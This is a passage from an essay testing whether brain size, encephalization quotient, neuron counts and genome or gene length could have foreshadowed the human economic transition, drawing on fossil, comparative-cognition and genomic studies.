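An observer two million years ago who had Hanson's full series and trusted its doubling time of 34 million years would have expected the largest brain on Earth to grow by about 4% over the next two million years. Judging from living descendants, that brain probably belonged to a whale. Human evolution would not have contradicted the forecast, because humans never came close to having the largest brain. *The Energy Dissipation Model* reports that elephants and whales have the largest brains of any living animals. *Implications of Brain Evolution* (2022), which compares 58 species of whales and dolphins with 76 primates, puts the human average at about 1,350 grams, well below the averages for many whales and dolphins.

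Relative brain size does better, since humans hold that record. But *The Energy Dissipation Model* dates similar increases in parrots, crows and the whale family to about 20 million years earlier, and none of these led to a new growth mode. Anyone using sharp rises in relative brain size to predict a new growth mode would have had at least three false alarms before the rise in humans.

Hanson gets around this by adding conditions. He writes that growth in a human-like economy seems to have awaited "a land-based animal with hands and a human-sized brain". This turns brain size into a threshold, and the extra conditions exclude whales and parrots. But they look like conditions one would add only after knowing which animal succeeded. The timing also fits poorly, because Hanson's human mode starts two million years ago, when hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees)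 had brains less than half the modern size.

| Group | Approximate date | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years ago | 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | 3 million years ago | 450 ml |
| Early Neanderthals, Spain | 400,000 years ago | 1,240 ml |
| Late Neanderthals | Before 40,000 years ago | 1,600–1,700 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Palaeolithic | Tens of thousands of years ago | 1,500 ml |
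| *Homo sapiens* | Today | 1,350 ml |

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives the oldest and late Palaeolithic figures, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the *Australopithecus* figure, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give the Neanderthal and present-day figures in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* Between the first two rows, brains grew at a rate that would have doubled their size in 11 million years. From *Australopithecus* to the late Palaeolithic, they doubled in size about every 1.7 million years.

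A much larger sample gives the same result. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into a list of 233 dated skulls, using the median volume and age for each. The line fitted to them rises by 0.416 natural-log units per million years, from about 375 ml at 3.2 million years ago to about 1,410 ml today. That is growth of 52% per million years, or a doubling every 1.7 million years, compared with 2% per million years for Hanson's long trend.

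So brain size in the hominin line grew about twenty times as fast as the trend that was supposed to lead up to it. If there was a warning, it was this departure from the trend. It appeared in one family of African apes, and an observer would have had to track that family separately to see it.

### The tempo of hominin brain growth

Researchers still dispute the shape of the hominin curve, and how early the departure showed depends on that shape. Gingerich grouped the skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, roughly the precision of their dates, and found four phases. Brain size barely changed between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stalled until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until near the end of the last ice age.

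On these dates, brain growth accelerated at about the time Hanson gives for the start of the human mode, which makes it part of the transition rather than an early sign of it. The long stall is a worse problem for forecasting, because an observer 800,000 years ago would have seen one burst of growth followed by 700,000 years of almost none, and could reasonably have concluded that brain growth had ended.

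The boundaries between the phases are uncertain, however. The first period of growth could statistically have begun as early as 2.3 million years ago, and the stall before it could have lasted until 1.7 million years ago. Whether hominin brains count as "growing" at a given time also depends partly on how finely the record is divided. Gingerich could no longer distinguish the growth phases from random drift when he used intervals of 50,000 years, or the stalls from drift when he used intervals of 200,000 years.

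Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a different conclusion by separating two possible sources of growth that a single trend line combines. Brains might have grown because new species started out with larger ones, or because they grew within each species over time. The team compiled 285 skulls and 431 estimates of body mass. They ran each statistical model 1,000 times, with different plausible family trees, dates, body weights and species labels, and counted an effect only if it was significant in 95% of the runs.

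After allowing for body size, Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew over time within species, with no separate trend between species. This growth was faster in later species. The correlation between a species' age and its rate of growth was 0.74, or 0.9 without Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest. This looks like gradual acceleration, and Püschel and colleagues present it as evidence against short bursts separated by long pauses. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also favours acceleration. Its model of steady growth with acceleration scores −23.4, compared with −17.6 for steady growth alone, on a measure where lower is better.

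*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* draws the opposite conclusion from much the same fossils, reporting stasis "remarkably often" and arguing that growth within species should have looked smoother. The two sides partly measure different things. Gingerich tracks total volume along one pooled lineage, while Püschel and colleagues track volume relative to body size in separate species. Püschel and colleagues' approach is better suited to finding a cause, and they treat uncertainty unusually thoroughly. But a forecaster would have needed to detect the acceleration while it was still slight, in the early species, which have the shallowest slopes and often very few skulls.

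Body size might conceivably have been an earlier indicator than brain size. According to the brain lag hypothesis, bodies grow first and brains catch up later, because a larger body uses less energy per kilogram and so frees some for the brain. A 1999 test by Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn found no such lag in primates. Dunbar repeated the test with the same measurements but newer genetic dates for when species separated. This time, pairs of species that had separated long ago tended to have larger brains for their bodies than pairs that had separated recently, as the hypothesis predicts, though time since separation explained only about a fifth of the variation.

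Dunbar then sorted the pairs into five groups. One contained only the human–chimpanzee pair, and he fitted a line to each of the other four. In the two groups made up mostly of closely related species, brain size took 2.0 and 8.6 million years to catch up with body size, and then overshot. These figures deserve caution because he sorted the pairs by their distance from a fitted line, which almost guarantees that the points in each group will lie close to a line of their own. A tight fit is therefore weak evidence that the groups are real.

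The lag would have been little use for hominins anyway. Some evidence suggests that australopithecines first became relatively large-bodied, but Dunbar places the sharp upturn in brain size at about 2.5 million years ago, when *Homo* appeared, and finds no matching change in body size. That upturn is half a million years before Hanson's date for the human transition, but the dates aren't good enough to establish a lead. Gingerich puts typical dating errors at around 100,000 years for fossils in the middle of the range, and his own best date for the upturn is 2.0 million years ago.

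Evolution may also never have selected for brain size itself. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models a female who divides her energy between growing her body, her brain and her ovarian follicles, and who uses skills stored in her brain to obtain more energy. Human-sized brains evolve in the model even though selection acts on follicles, because the genes that increase one also increase the other. This happens only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and what looks like culture that accumulates over generations. If that is right, large brains were partly a product of accumulating culture, and the culture would have been a better indicator than brain size for anyone who could observe it directly. The model is the only one of its kind so far, though, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that it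 makes some species reach their final brain size much too quickly.

### Brains and tools

For most of the period in which human brains grew, tools did not improve, which counts against the idea that bigger brains drove the human transition. The stone handaxe appeared about 1.7 million years ago and remained in use for well over a million years with fairly modest changes, while brain volume roughly doubled. The neurobiologist William Calvin says in Live Science's *Big Brains Not Always Better* that brain size grew gradually while cleverness increased in steps.

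According to Calvin, the largest step came between 50,000 and 70,000 years ago, when bone tools, sewing needles, throwing sticks, necklaces and cave paintings appeared. By then, people had had modern-sized brains for at least 100,000 years. Calvin concludes that a big brain was perhaps necessary for these inventions but clearly not sufficient. He suspects that people had lacked structured language, which could have spread from adults to children without any change in skull size.

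The steps may be exaggerated. Stone survives far better than wood, hide or speech, so a gradual improvement in most of what people made could look sudden in what remains. Larger brains may also have had uses other than toolmaking. Calvin suggests that they may have improved throwing or allowed sentences of two or three words, neither of which would leave much evidence. Even so, a gap of 100,000 years is hard to explain this way. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, slightly smaller than that of *Australopithecus* three million years earlier.

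Brain size could still be a very early signal, even if it increased 100,000 years before the transition. But to use it for a forecast, an observer would need to know the length of the lag, which can't be estimated from a single case. For most of those 100,000 years, the observer would naturally have concluded from the evidence that large brains made little difference.

The observer might also have picked the wrong species. Late Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 ml, larger than those of *Homo sapiens* at its peak, and in Püschel and colleagues' data no hominin's brain size increased faster. But Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago.

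After that, brain size is no guide to major transitions, because farming and industry both arrived while human brains either stayed the same size or shrank. Average human brain volume seems to have fallen from around 1,450–1,500 ml to about 1,350 ml, by one estimate within the last 3,000 years, though González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that researchers still dispute when and why the decline happened, and even whether it did.

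## Brain measures tested against the abilities of living animals

Fossil skulls show how large brains were, but not what the animals could do. Researchers can measure both in living animals. If a brain measure doesn't track the abilities of living animals, there is little reason to trust it as an early sign of the human transition.

Researchers have mostly tried four measures: brain size relative to body size (EQ), absolute brain size, the number of neurons in the whole brain, and the number in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles tasks such as recognising objects. Birds have no layered cortex like that of mammals, so researchers count the neurons in their pallium, a roughly equivalent region.

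### EQ and its critics

EQ needs a formula for the expected brain. Jerison's version for mammals, with brain weight E and body weight P both in grams, gives

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

| | Body weight | Expected brain | Actual brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 kg | 204 g | 1,350 g | 6.6 |
| Northern minke whale | 6,760 kg | 4,290 g | 2,684 g | 0.6 |

The whale's brain is twice as heavy as a human's but less than two-thirds as heavy as the formula predicts. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports the whale's weights.

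A species' EQ depends on which animals it is compared with. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* puts the human EQ at seven relative to other mammals but only three relative to other primates. Much of the human lead over other mammals therefore comes from being a primate.

Schoenemann (2010), in *The Meaning of Brain Size*, criticizes students of human evolution for treating EQ as though it were IQ. By the formula he uses, a cotton-top tamarin, a monkey with a brain of about 10 grams, has an EQ of 1.8, and a chimpanzee has 1.7. But the tamarin's brain is only about 4 grams heavier than its body size predicts, while the chimpanzee's is about 167 grams heavier. Treating the two as equally intelligent assumes that a larger body needs more neurons to do the same thinking. Schoenemann compares this assumption to expecting a radio in a dump truck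 to need more circuits than one in a small car.

He also argues that the demands a brain places on an animal depend on its absolute size, not on its EQ, because brain tissue uses energy in proportion to its total mass and bigger brains take longer to mature. Among non-human primates, age at first menstruation correlates with the logarithm of brain weight at 0.83 and with EQ at 0.59. If abilities depended on EQ, species could keep them while using less energy and maturing sooner by shrinking, yet hominin bodies grew.

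Carel van Schaik and colleagues proposed a replacement in *A farewell to EQ* (2021). They looked at primate species in which males are much heavier than females, and assumed in effect that the two sexes are equally capable. A line through the male and female averages shows how much brain size increases with body size when ability stays the same. Its slope is about 0.27, far below Jerison's two-thirds. An animal eight times as heavy as another would need a brain only about 1.8 times as large to match it, compared with four times under Jerison's formula. A chimpanzee weighs very roughly a hundred times as much as a tamarin, so it would need a brain about 3.5 times as large to match it, but its brain is about 40 times as large.

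The new line fits the results of primate cognition tests better than EQ does. Van Schaik and colleagues presume that their advice to drop EQ holds for mammals and birds generally, but the line itself may fit animals other than primates less well. The same slope ranks a five-tonne elephant with a five-kilogram brain slightly above a human.

The choice of measure also affects how an observer would have seen human evolution. Schoenemann quotes a 1996 argument by John Kappelman that EQ stayed fairly constant for nearly two million years of *Homo* before modern humans, which would predict "behavioral sameness". The fossil record shows that absolute brain volume rose over much of that period. Püschel and colleagues' larger sample does show growth relative to body size, but an observer using Kappelman's figures would have seen little change in EQ.

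### Tests of learning and self-control

Schoenemann thinks evidence from living animals should settle the matter, and for primates most of it favours absolute size. Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled results from a broad range of laboratory tasks and found that some primate species did consistently better than others, which suggests a general ability and not just skills suited to one habitat. They then compared eight brain measures as predictors of that ability. According to Grand Valley State University, they were surprised by how well overall brain size and overall neocortex size predicted it (the neocortex makes up most of the mammalian cortex). They published the result in 2007 as *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability*.

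Observations of wild primates are less one-sided. Schoenemann cites a 2002 study in which Simon Reader and Kevin Laland compared 32 species. They measured the "executive brain" (the neocortex plus a deeper region called the striatum) and counted published reports of innovation and social learning.

| Behaviour | Correlation with executive brain relative to brainstem | Correlation with absolute size of executive brain |
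|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Social learning | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The relative measure does slightly better here, but it compares one part of the brain with another, so it is not EQ. Neither measure predicts innovation precisely, since a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

Such results also depend on how researchers correct for size. *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition: Different Scaling Methods Produce Different Results* (Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik, 2000) notes that early comparisons suggested that finding food had driven primate intelligence, while later ones pointed to social life, but the two groups of studies had scaled brain size differently.

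The largest experiment covered 567 animals from 36 species, among them 23 primates and seven birds. Evan MacLean, an evolutionary anthropologist, published it with a large group of colleagues in 2014. They used two tasks, as *The comparative science of “self-control* describes:

- In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches a person move it somewhere else. Searching the old place counts as an error.
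- In the cylinder task, it learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The tube is then replaced with a transparent one, and reaching straight for the visible food counts as an error.

Absolute brain volume predicted success best. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* gives the strongest counterexample to encephalization quotient (EQ) as a predictor. Squirrel monkeys have an EQ of about 2.3, similar to that of chimpanzees and gorillas, but did far worse than either. The apes' brains are 15 to 20 times as large.

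The result seems to apply mostly to primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 re-analysis, reports that brain size predicted scores among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to beat chance (one in three) on the A-not-B task. The re-analysis concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to them, which seems too strong because the comparison included only three bird species and one rodent.

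Absolute brain size predicts birds' performance poorly. Ravens and jackdaws did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, although their brains are a small fraction of the size, according to *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*. Parrots did poorly on the task, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that they are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is what most psychologists mean by self-control. The cylinder task tests the simpler ability to hold back a useless movement, so MacLean's scores are a limited measure of intelligence.

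*Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (Song, Heldstab and colleagues, June 2026) gives a different reason to doubt brain size as a measure of cognition. The study looked at cognition alongside the brain's other jobs of running the body, processing the senses and controlling movement. Brain size predicted body size most strongly. It predicted cognitive, sensory and motor abilities somewhat less strongly, and about equally well. Cognition had evolved in step with sensory and motor abilities. A larger primate brain is therefore a sign of more ability of several kinds, and an observer could not have told from its size which kind was growing.

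### How to count neurons

If birds with tiny brains can match apes, perhaps brain size is just a stand-in for the number of neurons. This was hard to check until the early 2000s. Researchers counted cells in thin slices of brain under a microscope and estimated the total from those counts. But neurons branch so much that it is difficult to tell where one ends and the next begins.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, got round the problem by destroying the tissue. Each neuron has exactly one nucleus, so she counts nuclei. Her method, the isotropic fractionator, has four steps:

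1. Harden the brain with formaldehyde and mash it in detergent until only the nuclei are intact.
2. Add a dye that sticks to DNA, stir the liquid so that the nuclei spread evenly, and count them in a few tiny samples.
3. Multiply up to the full volume to get the total number of cells.
4. Add a second stain that marks the nuclei of neurons, and find what fraction of the cells carry it.

A rat brain comes to about 200 million neurons and a human brain to about 86 billion.

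The counts showed that the relationship between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of animals. SAPIENS compares two pairs of animals in which the larger brain weighs 190 times as much as the smaller. A capybara has 22 times as many neurons as a mouse, while a human has 134 times as many as a marmoset. Doubling brain weight therefore adds about 50% more neurons in the rodent pair and about 90% in the primate pair. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

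Wiring probably explains much of the difference. In rodents, larger brains have longer and thicker connecting fibres, which take up space. An agouti, a large rodent, has eight times as many cortical neurons as a mouse but 77 times as much white matter, the tissue that contains the fibres. A capuchin monkey has eight times as many cortical neurons as a galago, a small primate, but only 11 times as much white matter. Jon Kaas, who works with Herculano-Houzel, thinks that perhaps 1% of primates' neurons handle long-distance communication and the rest stay small.

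Robert Barton accepted that primates pack neurons more densely but was not convinced that their trend line is steeper, because Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in only about a dozen of the several hundred primate species. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots pack neurons more densely still, with about twice as many as primates with brains of similar size and a larger share of them in the forebrain.

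This would explain the crows' performance. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel compared MacLean's scores with cortical neuron counts and found that the counts predicted performance about as well as absolute brain size had, and also accounted for the birds. The Eurasian jay, a crow relative with a brain smaller than a walnut, has nearly 530 million neurons in its pallium.

Whales posed a problem for using cortical neuron counts to compare animals' abilities. Older counts from slices gave the minke whale 12.8 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale over 37 billion, more than twice the human average of 16 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, therefore dissolved the right half of a minke whale's brain and doubled the resulting count. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, a quarter of the older minke figure, and argue that earlier researchers had sampled too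 little tissue.

The new figure is probably more accurate, since it agrees with counts from the whale's land relatives, such as pigs and antelopes. But it comes from a single animal, and neurons made up only about 2% of the cells in the cortex. Random counting errors should mostly cancel across the 148 blocks of tissue, but a stain that missed some neurons would lower the count in every block. The team did not recount the pilot whale's neurons, but used the same scaling rule to predict about 3 billion.

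### Neurons and innovation in birds

Few studies have compared neuron counts with behaviour directly. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) report knowing of only one, published in 2022, that used measured counts throughout and also allowed for shared ancestry. Allowing for ancestry matters because closely related species tend to have similar brains and habits, so twenty parrot species provide fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence.

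The study used neuron counts for 111 bird species and more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or trying a new way of getting it. Observers had described these behaviours with words such as "novel" or "not noted before". The main test covered 99 species and left out owls, because few people watch them feeding. The analysis also adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species, the size of its range and whether it lives in cities, since all of these affect how often people notice new behaviour.

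Birds with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, even after allowing for body weight. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which has less to do with thinking, predicted innovation less well, as one would expect if the link between pallial neurons and innovation is real. The more innovative birds' neurons were less densely packed, because density falls as brains grow.

The same data help settle the argument between absolute and relative brain size, at least for birds, where absolute size fails as a measure. Pallial neurons were most numerous in birds whose brains were large both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies. The greater adjutant, a stork, has the heaviest brain (34 grams) of 1,976 species, but it is also a very large bird and drops to about 300th after a correction for body size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* similarly finds that innovation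 in birds tracks brain size only after such a correction, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have big brains and few recorded innovations.

Some of those big birds may be more innovative than field reports suggest. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports innovation in the group that includes emus and ostriches. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no relation between brain size and innovation rate in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions (r = −0.05). That was a plain correlation, with none of the corrections above, so it is only weak evidence against the link, though it does show how easily the link disappears.

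Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron counts matter but consider them too noisy to predict behaviour. They calculate that body size explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts across mammals and around 90% across primates. They also find that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate of their weight, and that ravens are similarly typical of their group. If extra neurons were purely for thinking, body size would probably not predict them so well. Evidence from within species is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains do better on tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no such effect of neuron number.

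### Six species ranked four ways

The table gives each animal's value on the four measures, with its rank in brackets. The elephant's EQ comes from *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, and its total neuron count comes from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The chimpanzee's neuron counts are estimated from its brain size, and the jay's EQ uses the formula for mammals.

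| Species | Brain weight | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g (3) | 6.6 (1) | 86 billion (2) | 16 billion (1) |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g (4) | 2.2–2.5 (2) | 27 billion (4) | 6 billion (2) |
| African elephant | 5,000 g (1) | 2.0 (3) | 257 billion (1) | 5.6 billion (3) |
| Northern minke whale | 2,684 g (2) | 0.6 (5) | 57 billion (3) | 3.2 billion (4) |
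| Eurasian jay | 4 g (5) | 1.0 (4) | 1.1 billion (5) | 0.5 billion (5) |
| Rat | 2 g (6) | 0.4–0.5 (6) | 0.2 billion (6) | 0.03 billion (6) |

Humans have lighter brains than both giants, and the elephant has three times as many neurons as humans. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that this reflects some sensory or motor speciality.

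EQ ranks humans first but misranks some other animals, placing the minke whale just above the rat and squirrel monkeys level with chimpanzees. The number of cortical neurons also ranks humans first, and it ranks large animals more sensibly. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, which gives the elephant's cortical count, notes that elephants are less able than chimpanzees at using tools or recognising themselves in mirrors. The neuron count clearly ranks the jay too low, since the jay's close relatives match great apes on the cylinder task with far fewer neurons. Its second and third places are too close to call because the chimpanzee's figure is an estimate.

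So cortical neuron count has the best claim of the four measures. But EQ once seemed just as convincing because it, too, ranked humans first. A measure that researchers prefer partly because it ranks humans first has not passed a test of prediction. Herculano-Houzel's count has stronger evidence than EQ had, because it is also supported by the bird data, which do not include humans.

Even a perfect neuron count would not have let an observer predict which increase would matter. The human cortex has only about twice as many neurons as that of a gorilla or an orangutan, which each have roughly 8 billion. Culture is the most likely reason that doubling was special, and it is not in any of these four columns.

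### Estimating neurons from a skull

A fossil skull shows the volume of the brain cavity and something of the brain's outer shape, but researchers must infer everything else, including the number of neurons, from living relatives. Estimates for *Tyrannosaurus rex* showed how unreliable this can be. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the number of neurons in its forebrain from the size of its braincase and suggested that large predatory dinosaurs had some of the mental abilities of monkeys. Kai Caspar and colleagues replied in *How smart was T. rex* (2024) that such estimates are "flawed proxies" for the behaviour of extinct animals.

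Estimates of a dinosaur's neuron count from its braincase depend on how much of the cavity the brain filled and which group's scaling rule applies. The brain fills 31–42% of the cavity in crocodiles and their relatives but up to all of it in modern birds, and dinosaurs sit between the two on the family tree. Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, assumed a 31% fill and the reptile rule. Three statistical methods gave 771, 422 and 378 million neurons. The third method accounts for the animal's position on the family tree, and its estimate has a 95% range from about 100 million to 1.3 billion. The bird rule would give a much higher number.

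Neuron counts are far easier to estimate for hominins, because their brains nearly filled the skull and their closest living relatives, apes and humans, fall on either side of them in brain size. In primates, brain mass rises roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.13, so an *Australopithecus* with a 450 ml brain probably had around 30 billion neurons.

That number, however, only restates the skull measurement, just as DeLong's output figures before 1820 only restate another measurement. If some hominin had evolved denser neurons or a different share of them in the cortex, its skull would look the same. Among living people, the studies collected in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found that cortical neuron counts varied by 100% or more between individuals, and the studies' averages ranged from 10 to 21 billion.

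## Genome size and gene length

Brain measures do not cover the time before animals had brains, but every organism has a genome, whose length can be measured in base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. Genome length seems a natural measure of how much biological design a lineage has accumulated, because an organism that does more things needs more instructions, and its offspring inherit those instructions mainly as DNA. If genomes had grown steadily from the first cells to mammals, their length would give a single scale for about four billion years of evolution.

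### Why raw genome size fails

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. The flowering plant *Paris japonica* has about 149 billion, according to *Recent updates and developments to plant genome size databases*. Among animals, *The Case for Junk DNA* reports that a lungfish genome is 40 times as large as the human one, and that every one of the more than 200 salamander genomes studied is between 4 and 35 times as large. A pufferfish manages with an eighth of the human amount. Some dinoflagellates, which are single-celled plankton, have 100 to 200 picograms of DNA per cell, compared with about 3 in a human nucleus, as *The Biochemistry and Evolution of the Dinoflagellate Nucleus* notes. (Older accounts often use an amoeba as the example, but *Re-evaluating evidence for giant genomes in amoebae* argues that those measurements were inflated by DNA from bacteria and viruses living inside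 the cells.)

Biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox, after their term for the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes. Much of the excess consists of transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, usually without benefiting the organism. *Selfish genetic elements* compares the Norway spruce with *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed. Both have around 30,000 genes, but transposons have made the spruce's genome about 100 times as large. Gene count doesn't track complexity well either, since a roundworm with about a thousand cells has roughly as many genes as a human.

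### Sharov and Gordon's trend

Alexei Sharov, a geneticist at the US National Institute on Aging, counted only functional, non-redundant DNA in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006), leaving out repeated copies and stretches with no apparent use. He had to guess somewhat at how much DNA is functional. About 5% of the mammalian genome is nearly the same in different species, so it presumably does something important. Long stretches free of transposons, where an insertion would probably do harm, make up 12–20%. Sharov used 15% as the functional share for mammals.

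He made similar estimates for four other groups and paired each with the date the group appeared. Prokaryotes are simple cells such as bacteria, and eukaryotes are complex cells with a nucleus, including those of animals and plants. The last column gives the doubling time implied by each pair of neighbouring rows.

| Group | Appeared (million years ago) | Functional DNA (million base pairs) | Basis of the estimate | Doubling time since the row above |
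|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 3,500 | 0.5 | Smallest known genomes | |
| Eukaryotes | 2,050 | 2.9 | Smallest known genome | 570 million years |
| Worms | 1,000 | 73 | 75% of a roundworm's genome | 230 million years |
| Fish | 500 | 133 | A third of a pufferfish's genome | 570 million years |
| Mammals | 125 | 480 | 15% of a mammal's genome | 200 million years |

The line that Sharov fitted to these five points is

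log₁₀(y) = 8.64 + 0.89x

where y is functional DNA in base pairs and x is time in billions of years, with negative values for the past. It rises 7.8-fold per billion years, which means a doubling about every 340 million years. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, present the same trend with a slightly longer doubling time of 376 million years.

There are three reasons to expect genome size to grow exponentially. A gene that makes DNA copying more accurate protects all the other genes, including ones that appear later. New genes mostly start as altered copies of old ones, so a larger genome supplies more raw material for them. A larger genome also supports more kinds of cells and chemistry, so new genes have more possible functions.

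Sharov and Gordon then extended the line back to a single base pair, which it reaches at x = −8.64 / 0.89, or 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere, took about five billion years to become as complex as bacteria, and reached Earth as spores. Sharov found it hard to believe that life began here, because functional DNA would have had to grow about 100,000-fold in a few hundred million years and then only about 1,000-fold in the next 3.5 billion.

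### Criticisms of the trend

The choice of points strongly affects the slope. The two earliest figures come from the smallest genomes of living organisms, mostly parasites, which tend to lose genes. Sharov knew this and considered the choice conservative, because smaller early genomes give a steeper line and a more recent origin of life. That is a fair defence of his date for the origin of life, but he may have exaggerated the growth rate, which is what a forecaster would want to know. He left out plants, partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly and he wanted to follow the "best performing" groups, so his trend follows record-holders, as Russell's trend in brain size does.

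The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. Eugene Koonin, one of the paper's reviewers, pointed out that only one of the five points represents prokaryotes, although they were the only life on Earth for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years. He knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time or afterwards, and thought it more likely that complexity grew explosively at first, stalled, and then grew again when eukaryotes appeared. Another reviewer, Chris Adami, said that his marathon times also fell along a straight line, but that it would be foolish to use it to predict when he would break the world record. Sharov replied that if prokaryotes evolved more slowly than eukaryotes, life must be even older. This follows only if growth was no faster before the first prokaryotes, which Koonin disputed.

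Later evidence favours Koonin. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero et al., 2024) estimates that LUCA, the organism from which all living cells descend, lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of about 2.75 million base pairs. Sharov's line gives about 80,000 base pairs at that date. The reconstructed genome is almost as large as his figure for the first eukaryotes two billion years later, so on these numbers genomes hardly grew for about half the history of life. Reconstructions of LUCA are uncertain. *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor* (Crapitto, Campbell et al., 2022) compared eight and found that no two agreed even moderately well on its proteins. Still, the genome estimate would have to be more than 30 times too high to fit Sharov's line.

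There is also a statistical objection. Errors in the dates tend to flatten a fitted line, which pushes the origin of life too far back. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, corrected for this by multiplying the slope by

λ = 1 + (variance of the dating errors) / (variance of the true dates)

With typical dating errors of 500 million years, λ is about 1.14, and the corrected line reaches one base pair about 8.5 billion years ago. The 95% range for the line includes an origin 4.5 billion years ago, so the data don't rule out life starting on Earth, though they don't favor it either. Moving the estimate itself to 4.5 billion years would take a λ of about 2.7, which implies typical dating errors of nearly 1.8 billion years. The case against Sharov and Gordon therefore depends much more on doubts about the assumption of a constant rate than on measurement error.

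Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred*, used a larger sample of 25,987 genomes, along with several other measures of complexity, and estimated an average date of 8.6 billion years ago for the origin of life. But Juckett still assumes constant growth and calls the analysis speculative. The genomes also fall into only about a dozen dated groups, and Juckett measures their total DNA, which has the same problem with transposons.

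Juckett also found that a genome ten times as long has about nine times as many genes among prokaryotes, but only about twice as many among eukaryotes. The way genomes grow seems to have changed when complex cells appeared.

### Gene length before complex cells

In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025) looked for that change inside genes. A gene encodes a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, using three base pairs for each amino acid. In bacteria and archaea (the two groups of prokaryotes), a gene is therefore about three times as long as its protein. Eukaryotic genes also contain introns, sections that do not code for protein.

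Muro and colleagues measured gene lengths in 33,627 genomes and protein lengths in 9,913 species, with 6,519 species in the final comparison. Across species, average protein length rises with average gene length until genes reach about 1,500 base pairs, then levels off at around 500 amino acids. Genes continue to lengthen beyond that point, but almost all of the extra DNA is non-coding. The average zebrafish gene has 31,084 base pairs, but the average zebrafish protein has only 538 amino acids, so about 95% of the gene is non-coding. The average human gene is more than twice as long as the average zebrafish gene.

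To put dates on this, Muro and colleagues modelled gene growth as repeated multiplication by random factors, which gives

L(t) = 554 × e^(0.00101t)

where L is average gene length in base pairs and t is millions of years since LUCA. Gene length doubles about every 690 million years and passes 1,500 base pairs after about a billion years. With LUCA at 3.6 billion years ago, that puts the threshold at 2.6 billion years ago, within the period of 2.9 to 2.3 billion years ago when eukaryotes probably emerged.

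The proposed explanation is that evolution could no longer find useful longer proteins. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so each one added to a chain multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20, and long chains are also harder to fold. Introns offered a way around this limit, because a cell can splice the pieces of one gene together in different ways to make several proteins.

Muro and colleagues compare the change to a phase transition in physics, such as cooling iron becoming magnetic. The non-coding share of genes stays near zero until average gene length reaches about 1,500 base pairs, then rises without a jump. Species near this threshold also differ most in how much non-coding DNA their genes contain, as expected near a phase transition.

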